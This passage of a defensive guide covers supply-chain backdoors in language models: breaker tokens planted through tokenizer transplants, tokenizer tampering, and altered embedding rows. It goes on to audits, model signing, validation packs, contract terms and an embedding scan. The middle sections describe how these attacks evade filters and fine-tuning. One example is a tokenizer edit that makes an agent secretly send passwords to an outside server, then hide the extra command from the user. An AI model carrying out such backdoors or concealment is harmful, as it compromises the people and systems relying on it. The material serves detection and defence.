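The researchers attacked 13 bases from five model families with one Gemma-2-2B donor, adding a different row to the donor for each base. Averaged over the three prompt sets, the breaker token appeared in more than 99% of answers from eight of the bases and more than 68% from ten. It never appeared in more than 3% of the donor's own answers. In a separate test, they put five breaker tokens into one donor at once. Each of the five bases tested then produced at least one of these tokens in every answer on at least one prompt set.

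The symptoms an adopter would notice depend on the pair of models. In one pair, the base model wrote only the breaker token. In another, the token appeared in 66% of answers but made up only 9.4% of the text, and the rest stayed readable. The attacker also chooses the token's spelling, so it could be an insult or an inconspicuous tag. Ordinary benchmarks would expose a model that repeats one token endlessly, but might well miss an occasional insult.

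#### Why the filters missed them

The researchers tested two filters. The first measures how much of a donor row lies outside the main directions of the donor's internal vectors, and the breaker tokens scored close to the middle of the normal range. The second, based on Land and Bartolo's indicators, flags rows that are among the shortest 1% or that point the same way as unused tokens. Of the 20 breaker tokens in the small pairs, it flagged five for having short rows and none for their direction.

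Liu and colleagues dismiss those five as a side effect that an attacker could avoid by controlling the row's length. An adopter should still take them seriously, because a careless attacker might leave the same trace. However, the filter would also flag 1% of the ordinary vocabulary.

They also prove a limit on any filter that relies on one statistic. Suppose an attacker can adjust the statistic freely, except for a share ε of ordinary tokens whose values are out of reach. If the filter misses at most a share δ of the planted rows, its false-positive rate must satisfy:

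false-positive rate ≥ 1 − δ − ε

For example, if ε is 5%, a filter that misses 10% of planted rows would flag at least 85% of ordinary tokens. The limit applies when the attacker knows which statistic the adopter uses and has enough freedom to match it. Combining several statistics helps only if the attacker cannot match them all.

Both filters examined rows in the donor. After the transplant, the new row in the base points towards the average vector from the base's last layer, so the token scores highly in almost any context. The rows of tokens that never appear in training drift away from that average. Checking the finished model for rows that align unusually well with the average may work better than scanning the donor, though this check could also flag common words.

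#### Fine-tuning and merging

Liu and colleagues also tested whether an adopter's ordinary later training could remove the problem by accident. They used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. In a Qwen2-0.5B base model, training on general instructions cut the token's appearance to 3% of answers to similar prompts, but it still appeared in 99% of continuations of Wikipedia text. Training on arithmetic removed it from arithmetic answers but left it in 64% of answers to general instructions.

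The result was better in a Qwen3-0.6B base model, where training on general instructions reduced the rate to 14% or less on most kinds of prompt, but the token still appeared in 87% of Wikipedia continuations. An adopter who fine-tunes a model and tests it only on the kind of task used in training could easily conclude that the token has gone.

Averaging the attacked model with a clean related model did not help either. The clean model has no embedding row for the added token, so the merging software copies the attacked row unchanged. In two model pairs, the token still appeared in at least 99% of answers after every merge.

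#### The audit for adopters

Because stored rows give such weak evidence, Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the base's behaviour before and after a transplant:

1. Run the same broad set of prompts on both versions. A clear rise in perplexity or repetition should block deployment, whether or not an attack caused it.
2. For every token t, calculate the change in the share of answers that contain it, Δ(t) = share after − share before. An ordinary transplant spreads small changes over many related tokens, whereas a breaker token shows up as one large increase.
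3. Give the model an almost empty prompt. Common words should lead its predictions, so a rare token at the top is suspicious.
4. Repeat the test with paraphrased prompts and several settings for the randomness of the output. A token that stays near the top regardless of the topic needs investigation.

If the audit finds only small, diffuse changes, the adopter can rerun the transplant with different settings. If one token dominates unrelated answers, the researchers advise quarantining the result, discarding the donor's files, and starting again from a trusted source or with a different transplant method.

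The second step is the most useful because it checks directly for the symptom. A token that appears in 1% of answers has about a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 256 prompts, but one that appears in 0.1% has only a 23% chance. The audit would also miss a token that appears only after a trigger the prompts don't contain.

Organisations that never transplant a tokenizer may still be exposed, because a provider may have transplanted one before publishing the model. Arcee's SuperNova-Medius, a legitimate public release, was made this way. An adopter should ask whether a model's vocabulary came from another model. Comparing the vocabulary with the original developer's may reveal an extra entry, but the comparison should cover each entry's text and embedding row as well as the total number of entries, because an attacker could reuse a reserved slot without changing that total.

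### Tokenizer tampering

An attacker can also leave every weight unchanged and edit the tokenizer. In the toy model, the number 1 stands for "cat". If someone edits the tokenizer so that 1 decodes to "dog", the model still predicts 1, but the user reads "dog". No scan of the weights can find this, because the edit doesn't change them.

In *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models*, Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) demonstrated an early version that altered the input. They modified tokenizers to give the model different tokens when chosen words appeared, and tested this on nine language models and three tasks. In one example, a sentence called Joe Biden one of the most unpopular presidents in US history. With the altered tokenizer, a sentiment classifier labelled it positive, and a translation model rendered "unpopular" as "popular". The tokenizers processed sentences without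 the chosen words normally, so an ordinary accuracy test would reveal very little.

In *Tokenizer Tampering*, a study from the security company HiddenLayer, Divyanshu (2026) altered the output instead. This can do more damage when the model acts as an agent, because other software carries out the commands it writes. Changing one string in the tokenizer of Microsoft's Phi-4 redirected web addresses through another server. A different one-string change turned a harmless request to list files into a command that deleted a file of secrets. A third added a hidden command to every action the model took, and that command sent passwords and access keys to an outside server.

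In the last demonstration, the user saw the original request completed as usual. The outside server had also sent back an instruction for the model not to mention the extra command. An adopter would therefore be more likely to find the attack in records of executed commands and network traffic than in the conversation.

A glitch-token test that prompts the model to repeat each token might flag the altered entry, because the model would output the wrong text. But the entry would be easy to overlook among the thousands of tokens that a model such as Gemma 4 31B fails to repeat even without tampering.

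Fine-tuning does not stop the attack, because it normally keeps the existing vocabulary. The attack also works in GGUF files. These contain the tokenizer, so a hash of the whole file covers it, but a comparison of the weights alone does not.

Divyanshu recommends integrity checks and signatures that cover the whole model package. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists tokenizer manipulation as a supply-chain risk and includes signed files and hashes among the defences. As with weights, these measures don't protect against a malicious provider. The adopter can detect a provider's changes to the tokenizer by decoding every token number with both the supplied tokenizer and the original developer's, then comparing the results. A difference may have an innocent cause, such as a token that a fine-tuner added, but an existing entry that now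 produces different text needs an explanation.

Code that runs the model can also alter embeddings during use, as *Embedding Poisoning* (2025) describes. A hash of the weight file does not cover that code. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) finds that the code is often less well protected than the weights.

### Evidence of use outside research

All of these examples come from researchers, none of whom reports finding such an attack in a model already in circulation. In *Tampered Tokenizers*, an article from the security consultancy ControlPlane, Holmes (2026) also names no real case of tokenizer tampering and attributes past compromises on Hugging Face to malicious code hidden in model files.

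This is only weak evidence that nobody has used the attacks. Holmes also reported that no public scanner for tokenizer tampering existed in May 2026, so a real case could have gone unnoticed. For now, an adopter who finds an anomalous row has good reason to suspect an accident first, but can't rule out an attack.

| Attack | What changes | Trace left | Check that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced trigger embeddings (Kurita and colleagues) | Weight file: trigger rows and other weights | Rare words that flip the label | Compare all weights with a reference model; plot flip rate against word frequency |
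| One altered word vector (Yang and colleagues) | Weight file: one row | One row differs from the reference, with its length unchanged | Compare rows; insert rare words into test sentences |
| Altered trigger rows in a generative model (Nie and colleagues) | Weight file: a few rows | Altered rows for ordinary words; similar answers to different inputs | Compare rows; test suspect words in varied prompts |
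| Breaker token (Liu and colleagues) | Donor's tokenizer and weight file: one added row | An unexplained vocabulary entry; after transplant, a token that appears too often | Compare vocabularies; audit behaviour before and after transplant |
| Tokenizer tampering (Huang and colleagues; Divyanshu) | Tokenizer file, or the metadata of a GGUF file | Text maps to the wrong token number, or the reverse; weights unchanged | Compare every entry with the developer's tokenizer; verify hashes and signatures |
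| Tampering with embeddings at run time | Code that runs the model | Nothing in the stored embedding table | Review the code and verify its hash |

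## What to require from a model provider

Most of the checks in that table need something from outside the model's files, such as the original tokenizer, the parent model or a trustworthy hash. The best time to ask the provider for these is before choosing the model. How much an adopter can require depends on the provider.

| Provider | What to require | If the provider does not supply it |
|---|---|---|
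| Developer under contract | Signed files, an AIBOM, a validation pack, notice of changes and incidents, audit rights | Negotiate, limit what the model may do, or choose another supplier |
| Open-weight developer with no contract | Hashes or signatures for every file, the model's parent and the source of its vocabulary, a security contact | Calculate the statistics in-house and keep a copy of the exact version tested |
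| Third party who fine-tunes, quantises or reposts | The exact parent version, a list of what changed, the recipe, and their own signature | Go back to the original developer's files |

A validation pack here means a short file of statistics and test results about the weights.

An open-weight developer has no obligation to the adopter, but anyone can calculate the statistics from the published weights. The adopter mainly needs information that can't be determined from the weights, such as which tokens the developer reserved on purpose.

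Of all providers, third parties need the closest questioning about which model theirs was derived from. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face document no parent. An adopter who wants a quantised copy can often avoid the problem by quantising the developer's own weights.

### What official guidance asks for

The eight-country guidance mentioned earlier is the closest thing to an official list of requirements. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first published it in October 2025, and agencies from seven other countries joined it for the revision of March 2026. It advises organisations to:

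- require an AIBOM and a software bill of materials (SBOM, the equivalent list for ordinary software)
- check hashes and digital signatures
- test a model's performance before use and periodically afterwards
- keep a register of the exact versions they have verified, tested and approved
- make sure that direct and third-party suppliers report vulnerabilities and incidents on discovery
- put security requirements in contracts, which could include audit rights and continuity terms.

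The guidance doesn't mention embedding statistics. It suggests pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model to reduce some kinds of poisoning, but an adopter should not accept these steps as a provider's only defence. Pruning and fine-tuning barely weakened the embedding backdoor that Nie and colleagues put in Llama-3-70B.

### The state of AIBOM standards

AIBOMs still have no agreed minimum content. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of "minimum elements" in May, in seven clusters covering the document itself, the system, its models, its datasets, its infrastructure, its security and its performance. For each model, the list includes the producer, version, licence, lineage and a hash. The elements are voluntary, although the law firm Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests they could help organisations meet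 some obligations under the EU AI Act.

The G7 list includes statistics such as the mean and variance for datasets, but not for weights. It mentions the tokenizer only as an example of how a system or model prepares its input. The model hash can cover "the weights or model file or other model related artifacts", so a provider could follow the list without hashing the tokenizer. An adopter worried about tokenizer tampering should ask for a hash of every file.

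In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo from the US think tank IST, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue that the G7's 48 fields cannot serve as a baseline because none is mandatory and some, such as "security controls", are open-ended. They propose a shorter starting list, which for models includes identity, integrity, licence, supplier, original developer and lineage. They want the AIBOM to record information as a known unknown if the supplier will not disclose it.

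CISA, the US cyber-security agency, and its partners updated the general SBOM list in July. The new version, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), adds a hash for each component and a signature by the SBOM's author. It applies to AI software but adds no AI-specific elements, and refers readers to the G7 document for those. It doesn't cover whether the data is accurate or complete, so a signed SBOM can still be wrong or incomplete.

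The two common file formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can both describe models and datasets. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), which recounts how the SPDX version was developed, presents CycloneDX as a credible alternative. Adopters can reasonably accept either. For now, a sensible request is the G7's model cluster, a hash for every file, and an explicit "unknown" wherever the provider cannot or will not answer.

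### How model signing works

Signing protects a whole set of files at once. The method in the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a framework from an industry group known as CoSAI, works like this:

1. The provider calculates a hash for each file in the model.
2. They list the hashes in a manifest and sign it.
3. They publish the signature in a separate file, so the method works with any model format.
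4. The adopter checks that the signer is someone they have decided to trust, and that the signature is valid.
5. The adopter recalculates the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest.

If someone edits the tokenizer after signing, its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest, even though the weights still pass. The manifest also lets adopters verify only the files they use, which saves time with large models. They should still check the tokenizer, the chat template and any code, and reject files that the manifest does not list.

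Someone who steals a signing key can use it to sign malicious files. One protection is to sign with certificates that expire quickly. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that an adopter can still verify the signature after the certificate expires.

CoSAI's framework also extends signing from files to statements about them. A provider can sign a claim about a model's integrity, how they made it, or any other property, in the form "model X has property P, as attested by identity A". The last kind of claim would suit a validation pack. Others can sign such claims too, so an independent tester could vouch for the pack's figures.

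The framework describes three levels of maturity, which correspond roughly to what an adopter can ask of different providers. An adopter can fairly ask any provider for basic integrity signatures. Signature chaining links a model to the models it came from, so it matters most for fine-tuners and quantisers, who should add a new signature whenever they alter a model. An adopter can also reasonably write into a contract a requirement for structured attestations about how the developer made and tested the model.

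CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as possible after training, because an insider could tamper with it before publication. A second signature at publication is also useful. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, so signing is practical at scale. But CoSAI says a signature does not guarantee a model's performance or robustness.

### A statistical validation pack

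No official document described here requires providers to supply embedding statistics, so the pack below is a recommendation based on the research. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) makes the related argument that embedding audits and frequency analysis should be standard when developers evaluate tokenizers. Every figure in the pack should come with the hash of the files it describes and the name and version of the tool that produced it.

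#### Row count and vocabulary size

The provider should give the number of rows in the embedding table and the output matrix, the number of entries in the tokenizer, and the reason for any difference. Spare rows are common, so the adopter is looking only for rows that nobody can explain. *From Where Words Come* (2026) notes that Qwen 2.5 Coder has unused rows beyond its known vocabulary, and *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, 2026) reports 128 rows of zeros in GLM-4.7.

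#### Reserved and untrained tokens

The pack should list the token numbers the developer deliberately left untrained. CodeGemma labels such entries as unused, and StarCoder2 has a documented set of them. The list explains some outliers in advance and supplies the known untrained rows that Land and Bartolo's direction indicator needs. A developer can also create these rows on purpose. For example, *MUTANT* (2025), a paper on designing multilingual tokenizers, added dummy tokens that never occurred in the training data and used their average row to find under-trained tokens.

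If a fine-tuner's copy has a very different row in a reserved slot, the fine-tuner should be able to say what they used the slot for.

#### Row norms in both matrices

For each matrix, the provider should report the shortest and longest row, the median, and the 1st and 99th percentiles of row length. They should also say whether the model ties its embeddings. Quemy uses a convenient summary of the short end:

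tail ratio = 1st percentile of row norms / median row norm

The ratio is the 1st-percentile row length divided by the median, so if the median is 1.0 and 1% of rows are shorter than 0.2, the ratio is 0.2. A low ratio means that the shortest rows are far below normal length. Among the eleven models in Quemy's main comparison, only the three with tied embeddings lacked a tail of unusually short rows, so the ratio is only comparable between models that are both tied or both untied. Quemy measured only the embedding table, which is a reason to ask for the output matrix separately.

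The ratio is most useful for checking that the provider's report and the adopter's files describe the same table. A low ratio does not prove under-training, because the shortest rows in GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro tended to belong to frequent tokens.

#### Confirmed under-trained tokens

The provider should list the tokens that failed a prompting test, with the prompts, the pass mark and the number of tokens tested. A total means little without these details, as the very different counts for Llama 2 7B showed.

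A list of under-trained tokens based only on short embedding rows is not enough. Quemy found that only 50 of the 97 GPT-2 tokens confirmed as under-trained by prompting were among the shortest tenth of rows. All 36 confirmed tokens in Pythia-6.9B were among the shortest tenth, but the detector's candidates had been selected by row length.

#### Rows changed since the parent model

For a derived model, the pack should give the size of the change in every row that it shares with its parent:

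change = ‖e_new − e_parent‖

The provider should report how many rows are unchanged, which rows changed most, and which tokens those rows represent. Word frequency helps to interpret the changes, because ordinary fine-tuning has more opportunities to move the rows of common words. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes an earlier method for BERT that divided each word's change by the logarithm of its frequency. Trigger words scored about 0.44 and ordinary words less than 0.1.

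A report that no embedding rows changed does not show that the model is safe. Some fine-tuners freeze the embedding table and train only the other weights, and the same paper studies backdoors in models made this way. The provider should therefore also list the other parts of the model that changed. For a quantised copy, the provider should report whether any row differs by much more than rounding would explain.

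#### Backdoor tests

A report that a scan found nothing is uninformative without details of the scanner. The provider should give the scanner's version and settings, the types of trigger it is designed to detect, how many clean and backdoored models its makers tested it on, and its error rate on each group.

The number of models matters because a perfect score on a small test proves little. If a scanner raises no false alarms on n independent clean models, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is:

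1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 20 models the limit is about 14%, and with 300 it is about 1%. The same calculation applies to missed backdoors.

### Judging the answers

#### When the weights are open

An adopter with the weights should check the hashes to confirm that the files are the ones the provider measured, then recalculate the figures. Row counts, norms and changes from the parent model should match, apart from small rounding differences. The adopter need only repeat the prompting test on a random sample of tokens from the provider's list and a similar number that are not on it.

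A mismatch may only mean that the provider measured a different version of the model or ran it at a different numerical precision, so the adopter should ask the provider before suspecting anything worse. If the provider cannot explain the mismatch, the adopter should not deploy the model.

The adopter can also check whether a model derives from its claimed parent. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, compares samples of the two models' weights. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it reads 100 to 300 MB instead of about 15 GB, and takes about two minutes without a graphics processor. It also works on quantised copies. A quantised copy of Mistral-7B had a similarity of 0.998 to its parent and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape.

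In a test on real models, the tool picked the correct parent for all 13 models whose parent was among the candidates. That is encouraging, but a tool with a true success rate of 79% would get all 13 right about one time in twenty. Bin Adil and Aamir also say that a determined adversary may evade it. The tool samples the model's internal layers, so it could confirm a model's parent even if one embedding row were poisoned. The adopter still needs to compare the embedding rows.

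#### When the weights are closed

If the developer keeps the weights private, the adopter has to rely largely on signed statements, called attestations. A valid signature proves who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but the statement may still be false. Under CoSAI's approach, an adopter who discovers a false claim trusts that signer less. An attestation is therefore more credible from a provider that could lose its reputation or a contract if the claim proved false.

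A provider's attestation is more useful when it is specific. Friedman and Leiserson point out that contract law and laws against false claims can deter dishonest attestations if the requirements are clear enough. It is much easier to prove that a provider misstated the number of rows in a named file than that it falsely claimed to follow "industry best practice".

A better option is to have an independent tester examine the weights on the provider's premises and sign the results. The adopter can also prompt the hosted model with some of the tokens the provider lists as under-trained. If those tokens fail as described, the list probably belongs to that model, although this doesn't test for backdoors. The provider should state which version it is serving, since it can change a hosted model without sending the adopter any files.

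### A one-page questionnaire

| Question | Good answer | Poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the model's parent? | Exact version and hash, or an explicit "not disclosed" | "It's based on Llama" |
| How can we verify the files? | A signed manifest covering weights, tokenizer, template, configuration and code | A hash of the weights only |
| Where did the vocabulary come from? | Names any donor model and lists added or altered entries | "We use a standard tokenizer" |
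| How many rows and tokenizer entries are there? | Counts for both matrices, with spare rows explained | The vocabulary size from the model card |
| Which tokens are reserved or under-trained? | Token numbers, test prompts, pass mark and number tested | "None" |
| How are row norms distributed? | Percentiles for both matrices, and whether they are tied | "Within the normal range" |
| What changed since the parent? | Number of changed rows, the largest changes, and other weights altered | "Light fine-tuning" |
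| How did you test for backdoors? | Tool version, settings, sample sizes, error rates and known gaps | "Our scan was clean" |
| How will you report changes and incidents? | A named contact and fixed deadlines | "See our website" |
| Who can check these answers? | Anyone with the weights, or a named independent tester | "We certify them ourselves" |

A provider that reports no under-trained tokens has probably not looked for them, since almost every model has some, judging by Land and Bartolo's counts. "Not disclosed" is an acceptable answer about lineage because it is at least clear, but the adopter still has to decide whether they can accept the missing information.

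### Sample contract terms

The eight-country guidance includes suggested contract topics but no wording. The terms below are a starting point for a lawyer to adapt, and the deadlines are negotiable. "Model Package" means the weights, tokenizer, chat template, configuration and any code the provider supplies to run the model.

1. **Change notice.** The Provider shall give the Customer at least 10 working days' written notice before changing any file in the Model Package or any hosted version that the Customer uses. The notice shall give the reason for the change and the old and new hash of each affected file. If the weights or tokenizer change, the Provider shall also supply an updated validation pack. For an urgent security fix, the Provider may give notice on release.
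2. **Earlier versions.** The Provider shall keep the previous version available to the Customer for at least 12 months, unless continued use would be unsafe.
3. **Incident notice.** The Provider shall notify the Customer within 24 hours of discovering, or having reasonable grounds to suspect, an unauthorised change to the Model Package, the compromise of a signing key, or a backdoor in the model or its parent. The notice shall identify the affected versions and recommend immediate action. The Provider shall then send updates at least every two working days until both parties agree that the incident is closed.
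4. **Suppliers.** The Provider shall require its own model suppliers to give equivalent notices, and shall pass them on without delay.
5. **Accuracy and audit.** The Provider warrants that the validation pack accurately describes the files whose hashes it lists. The Customer, or an independent tester bound by confidentiality, may recalculate any figure in it.

The change notice covers every file because a term limited to the weights would not have covered Google's repair of the Gemma 4 chat template. The incident notice applies to reasonable suspicion because proving that a model has a backdoor can take much longer than 24 hours. The incident notice excludes ordinary under-trained tokens, which would otherwise generate constant alerts. Any legal duty to report an incident applies in addition to these terms.

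### Objections

Many providers will refuse at least some of these requirements. Friedman and Leiserson note that many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets. They also warn that non-standard requests burden vendors, who have to present similar information differently for each customer. Adopters can reduce that burden by accepting SPDX or CycloneDX and asking for figures that existing tools already produce.

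A provider may reasonably insist on sharing its list of glitch tokens only in confidence, because they can help people bypass a model's safety mechanisms. It has less apparent need to keep row counts and norms secret, especially when the weights are public. If it still refuses to share them, the decision should depend on how the adopter will use the model. An unanswered question may be tolerable for a tool that drafts internal memos, but not for an agent that can run commands or make payments.

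A malicious provider could also supply figures that look normal. If the provider measured a clean model and shipped a different one, recalculating the figures from the shipped weights would expose the difference. But the figures might be accurate and the model might still have a backdoor, for example in weights outside the embedding table. A good validation pack is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

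It is still worth having, because it can reveal accidental faults, careless tampering and changes made by intermediaries. It also gives the adopter a baseline, so someone who notices a strange embedding row a year after deployment can check whether it looked the same when the weights arrived.

These requirements could favour large suppliers, because they have staff to handle the paperwork. The embedding statistics take little compute, but backdoor tests and legal negotiations can be expensive. An adopter should not reject a small open-weight developer for lacking a pack whose contents the adopter could mostly calculate itself. One independent tester could also publish signed results for a popular model, so that its other users don't have to repeat the work.

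Small suppliers may do better than large ones on some questions. For example, the token counts from OLMo's developers are better evidence about under-trained tokens than any statement from a company that keeps its data secret. Adopters should therefore give more credit for answers they can verify than for extensive paperwork.

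## Scanning an embedding table, step by step

An adopter can scan an embedding table with or without a validation pack. The scan ranks the rows that look unusual, compares them with a reference model if there is one, and tests the suspicious rows by prompting the model. It uses the tokenizer to match each row to its token, so the adopter should first compare the tokenizer with the original developer's.

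The example below uses the invoice-sorting model with the trigger "amber lantern". Suppose the model has untied embeddings and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the same size as Llama 3's. Suppose also that the provider says it didn't change the parent model's embeddings. All the figures for this model are invented.

### Step 1: Set aside tokens that need separate checks

The adopter first lists the tokens that have odd rows for known reasons or do not work in ordinary prompts, because these would otherwise crowd out more interesting candidates.

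| Group | How to find it | Separate check |
|---|---|---|
| Special tokens, including control tokens and reserved slots | Read the list in the tokenizer files | Compare each row with the parent's |
| Unreachable tokens, which the tokenizer never produces from text | Decode the token number to text and encode it again; a reachable token gives the same single number | Examine the output row, since the model may still write the token |
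| Partial-byte tokens, which hold only part of a character | Look for bytes that do not form valid text alone | Test them in pairs |

This step can remove a lot of clutter. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) includes a histogram of row lengths for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, which shows about 936 very short rows. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card gives a vocabulary of 201,088, so these were about 0.5% of the table. Step 1 would set aside all these rows, which belonged to reserved tokens, single bytes and one fragment that seems to mix two Chinese text encodings.

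These tokens still need checking. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) audited 256 chat tokenizers and found that ordinary prompt text could produce control tokens in all of them. An attacker could therefore plant a backdoor in a control token's row and trigger it by typing the token's name.

Partial-byte tokens can cause trouble even when they are well trained. *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,224 of them in Llama 3.1. The researchers joined those in the better-trained half of the vocabulary into unlikely pairs, such as a Japanese character followed by a Chinese one. Llama 3.1 could not repeat 48 of 100 such pairs on any of four prompts, but had no such failures with 100 pairs of complete tokens. When the researchers split the same text at character boundaries instead, the failure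 rate fell to 5%.

In the worked example, the adopter sets aside 256 special tokens, 1,200 partial-byte tokens and 300 unreachable ones, which leaves 126,500.

### Step 2: Calculate the indicators

For each remaining token, the adopter calculates the length of its row in the embedding table and in the output matrix. They also calculate the cosine distance between the token's output row and the average output row of known untrained tokens, such as those in the reserved slots from step 1. This produces three numbers per token for an untied model and two for a tied one. Both matrices are worth checking in an untied model because a token's row can be unusual in only one of them.

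### Step 3: Standardise with the median

A row length of 1.30 means little until the adopter knows what is normal for that table. The usual approach is to subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, but outliers distort both. The median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) are more robust. The MAD is the median distance of the values from their own median, and the score for a value x is:

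score = 0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD

If the values follow a normal distribution, the factor 0.6745 makes the score equivalent to a number of standard deviations.

Among seven rows with lengths 0.95, 0.98, 1.00, 1.01, 1.03, 1.05 and 3.00, the last is clearly odd, but it raises the mean to 1.29 and the standard deviation to 0.76, so it is only 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. The median is 1.01 and the MAD is 0.03, which gives the same row a score of about 45.

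In the worked example, the embedding table has 126,500 rows, with a median length of 1.00 and a MAD of 0.04. The longest row belongs to " lantern", at 1.30. The table also has 2,530 short rows from untrained tokens, with an average length of 0.20. These short rows raise the standard deviation to about 0.13, so " lantern" is only about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, while its robust score, based on the median and MAD, is 5.1. A single outlier could not distort a table of this size so much.

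### Step 4: Rank both tails

Even if row lengths followed a normal distribution, a clean table would have some extreme scores, because it has so many rows. In a table of 128,256, the expected numbers are:

| Flag scores beyond | Rows flagged by chance |
|---|---|
| ±3 | 346 |
| ±3.5 | 60 |
| ±4 | 8 |
| ±5 | 0.07 |

Using several indicators adds false alarms. Three indicators with a cutoff of 3 would produce up to 1,039 flags by chance, though some tokens would be flagged more than once.

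A cut at 5 is less safe than it looks because real tables often have two peaks, one for trained rows and a smaller one for untrained rows. In gpt-oss, the 936 short rows formed a separate peak, and the long rows were not normally distributed either. In the worked example, a cut at 5 flags 2,531 rows, when the normal distribution predicts fewer than one, and almost all of them arose by accident during training.

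Ranking the tokens is safer than setting a cut-off because it doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. The adopter decides how many tokens they can test and starts with the most extreme. Land and Bartolo tested the top 2%, and *MUTANT* also ranked the rows nearest to its untrained reference instead of setting a cut-off. But every table has a top 2%, so a high rank is only a reason to test a token.

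The two tails need separate lists. If the adopter ranked the rows in the worked example by absolute score, the 2,530 short rows would exactly fill the top 2%, and " lantern" would rank 2,531st.

The long tail can also contain accidental glitch tokens. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that many of the long rows in GPT-2's output matrix belong to rare tokens, including known glitch tokens. In gpt-oss, the longest embedding rows include both very common English words and obscure strings. Finke took the 50 longest rows for Chinese tokens and asked several OpenAI models to translate each token. The models recognised some but repeatedly failed on many others.

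In the worked example, the adopter decides to test the 2,530 shortest rows in the embedding table and the 250 longest. The output matrix adds no new candidates.

### Step 5: Compare each row with the reference

With a reference model, the adopter can look for rows that changed as well as rows that look odd. The adopter should match rows by the token's text, because a provider may have renumbered the vocabulary. They should also convert both tables to the same number format, then calculate how far each row has moved using the formula from the validation pack.

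This comparison should cover the whole vocabulary, including the tokens set aside in step 1. If the provider says it left the embeddings untouched, any changed row is a finding, however small the change. The change may have an innocent explanation, such as a new control token in a reserved slot, but the provider's statement was still wrong and the provider needs to explain why.

In the worked example, 128,254 rows match the parent exactly. The two that differ belong to " lantern" and " amber". The " amber" row has a length of 1.01, so its score is only 0.2 and it would not have been found by ranking rows by length.

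#### When fine-tuning has changed the embeddings

The comparison is harder if the provider trained the embeddings, because thousands of rows will have changed for ordinary reasons. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, proposed a score that takes word frequency into account:

shift score = ‖e_suspect − e_parent‖ / log(max(f, 20))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in a large collection of normal text. The paper shows that, under certain assumptions, an ordinary word's shift grows roughly with the logarithm of f. A trigger word breaks this pattern because it is much more common in the attacker's training data than in normal text.

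Suppose two words both move by 1.3, but one occurs a million times in the reference text and the other 20 times. Dividing each movement by the natural logarithm of the word's count gives the common word a score of 1.3 / 13.8 = 0.09 and the rare word a score of 1.3 / 3.0 = 0.43.

In a backdoored BERT model that classified film reviews, the trigger word scored 0.4353 and the other words scored below 0.1. Embedding purification (E-PUR) resets the 200 highest-scoring rows to their values in the parent model. This replaces many harmless rows too, but the adopter doesn't need to know which word is the trigger.

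Resetting rows removes only the part of a backdoor that is in the embeddings. Zhang and colleagues combined E-PUR with fine-pruning, which sets some of the other weights to zero and then trains the model on clean data. They tried this on seven backdoors, all of which worked every time after fine-pruning alone. With E-PUR added, the three planted by manipulating embeddings worked about 11% of the time on average, while the other four still worked every time.

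Fine-mixing deals with the other weights. It keeps a random share of the suspect model's weights, replaces the rest with the parent's, and trains the mixture on a small clean dataset. With E-PUR and 64 clean sentences, it cut the average success rate of the seven backdoors from 100% to 16.6%, while accuracy fell from 91.7% to 89.5%. In tests reported in *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel* (2023), backdoors worked 23.6% of the time after a later method, Fine-purifying, compared with 36.5% after Fine-mixing.

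The shift score can miss a trigger. An attacker can keep the trigger's row from moving far, and a common word such as "literally" can move further than a rare one before it stands out. The gap between 0.1 and 0.44 comes from a single BERT classifier, so adopters scanning a modern language model should use the score to rank tokens and not treat 0.1 as a threshold.

Clean fine-tunes of the same parent can provide a better baseline. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* ranks tokens by how strongly changes in a model's internal layers affect them. The raw rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78, so most of the pattern had nothing to do with a backdoor. The remedy was to compare each token's score with its scores in a handful of clean fine-tunes. The same idea should work for embedding rows:

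relative change = (change in suspect − average change in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

Five clean models were enough in that study. The adopter should first rescale each model's changes to the same typical size, since a higher learning rate moves all the rows further. In the study, this kind of rescaling reduced the clean models wrongly flagged from two of six to none.

### Step 6: Confirm candidates by prompting

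The adopter now needs to check whether each candidate token is under-trained and whether it changes the model's behaviour in a way that suggests a backdoor.

For the first question, Land and Bartolo's three-prompt test is a good default. In Llama 3 8B, it confirmed 556 of 2,540 candidates, or 22%. The broader test that Tang and colleagues used flagged 22,026 of the 128,256 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B. Because the count depends so heavily on the test, the adopter should choose the test before seeing the results.

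Running the same test on the parent shows which failures the model inherited. If a token fails in both models and its row is unchanged, the failure is almost certainly an old accident.

A planted trigger may pass this test, because the model may have learned the word well. If a token has an outlier row but the model handles it normally, under-training does not explain the row. The adopter should then insert the token into a range of normal inputs and compare the model's outputs with those it gives for the same inputs without the token. If the parent model does the same job, the adopter should also compare them with the parent's outputs.

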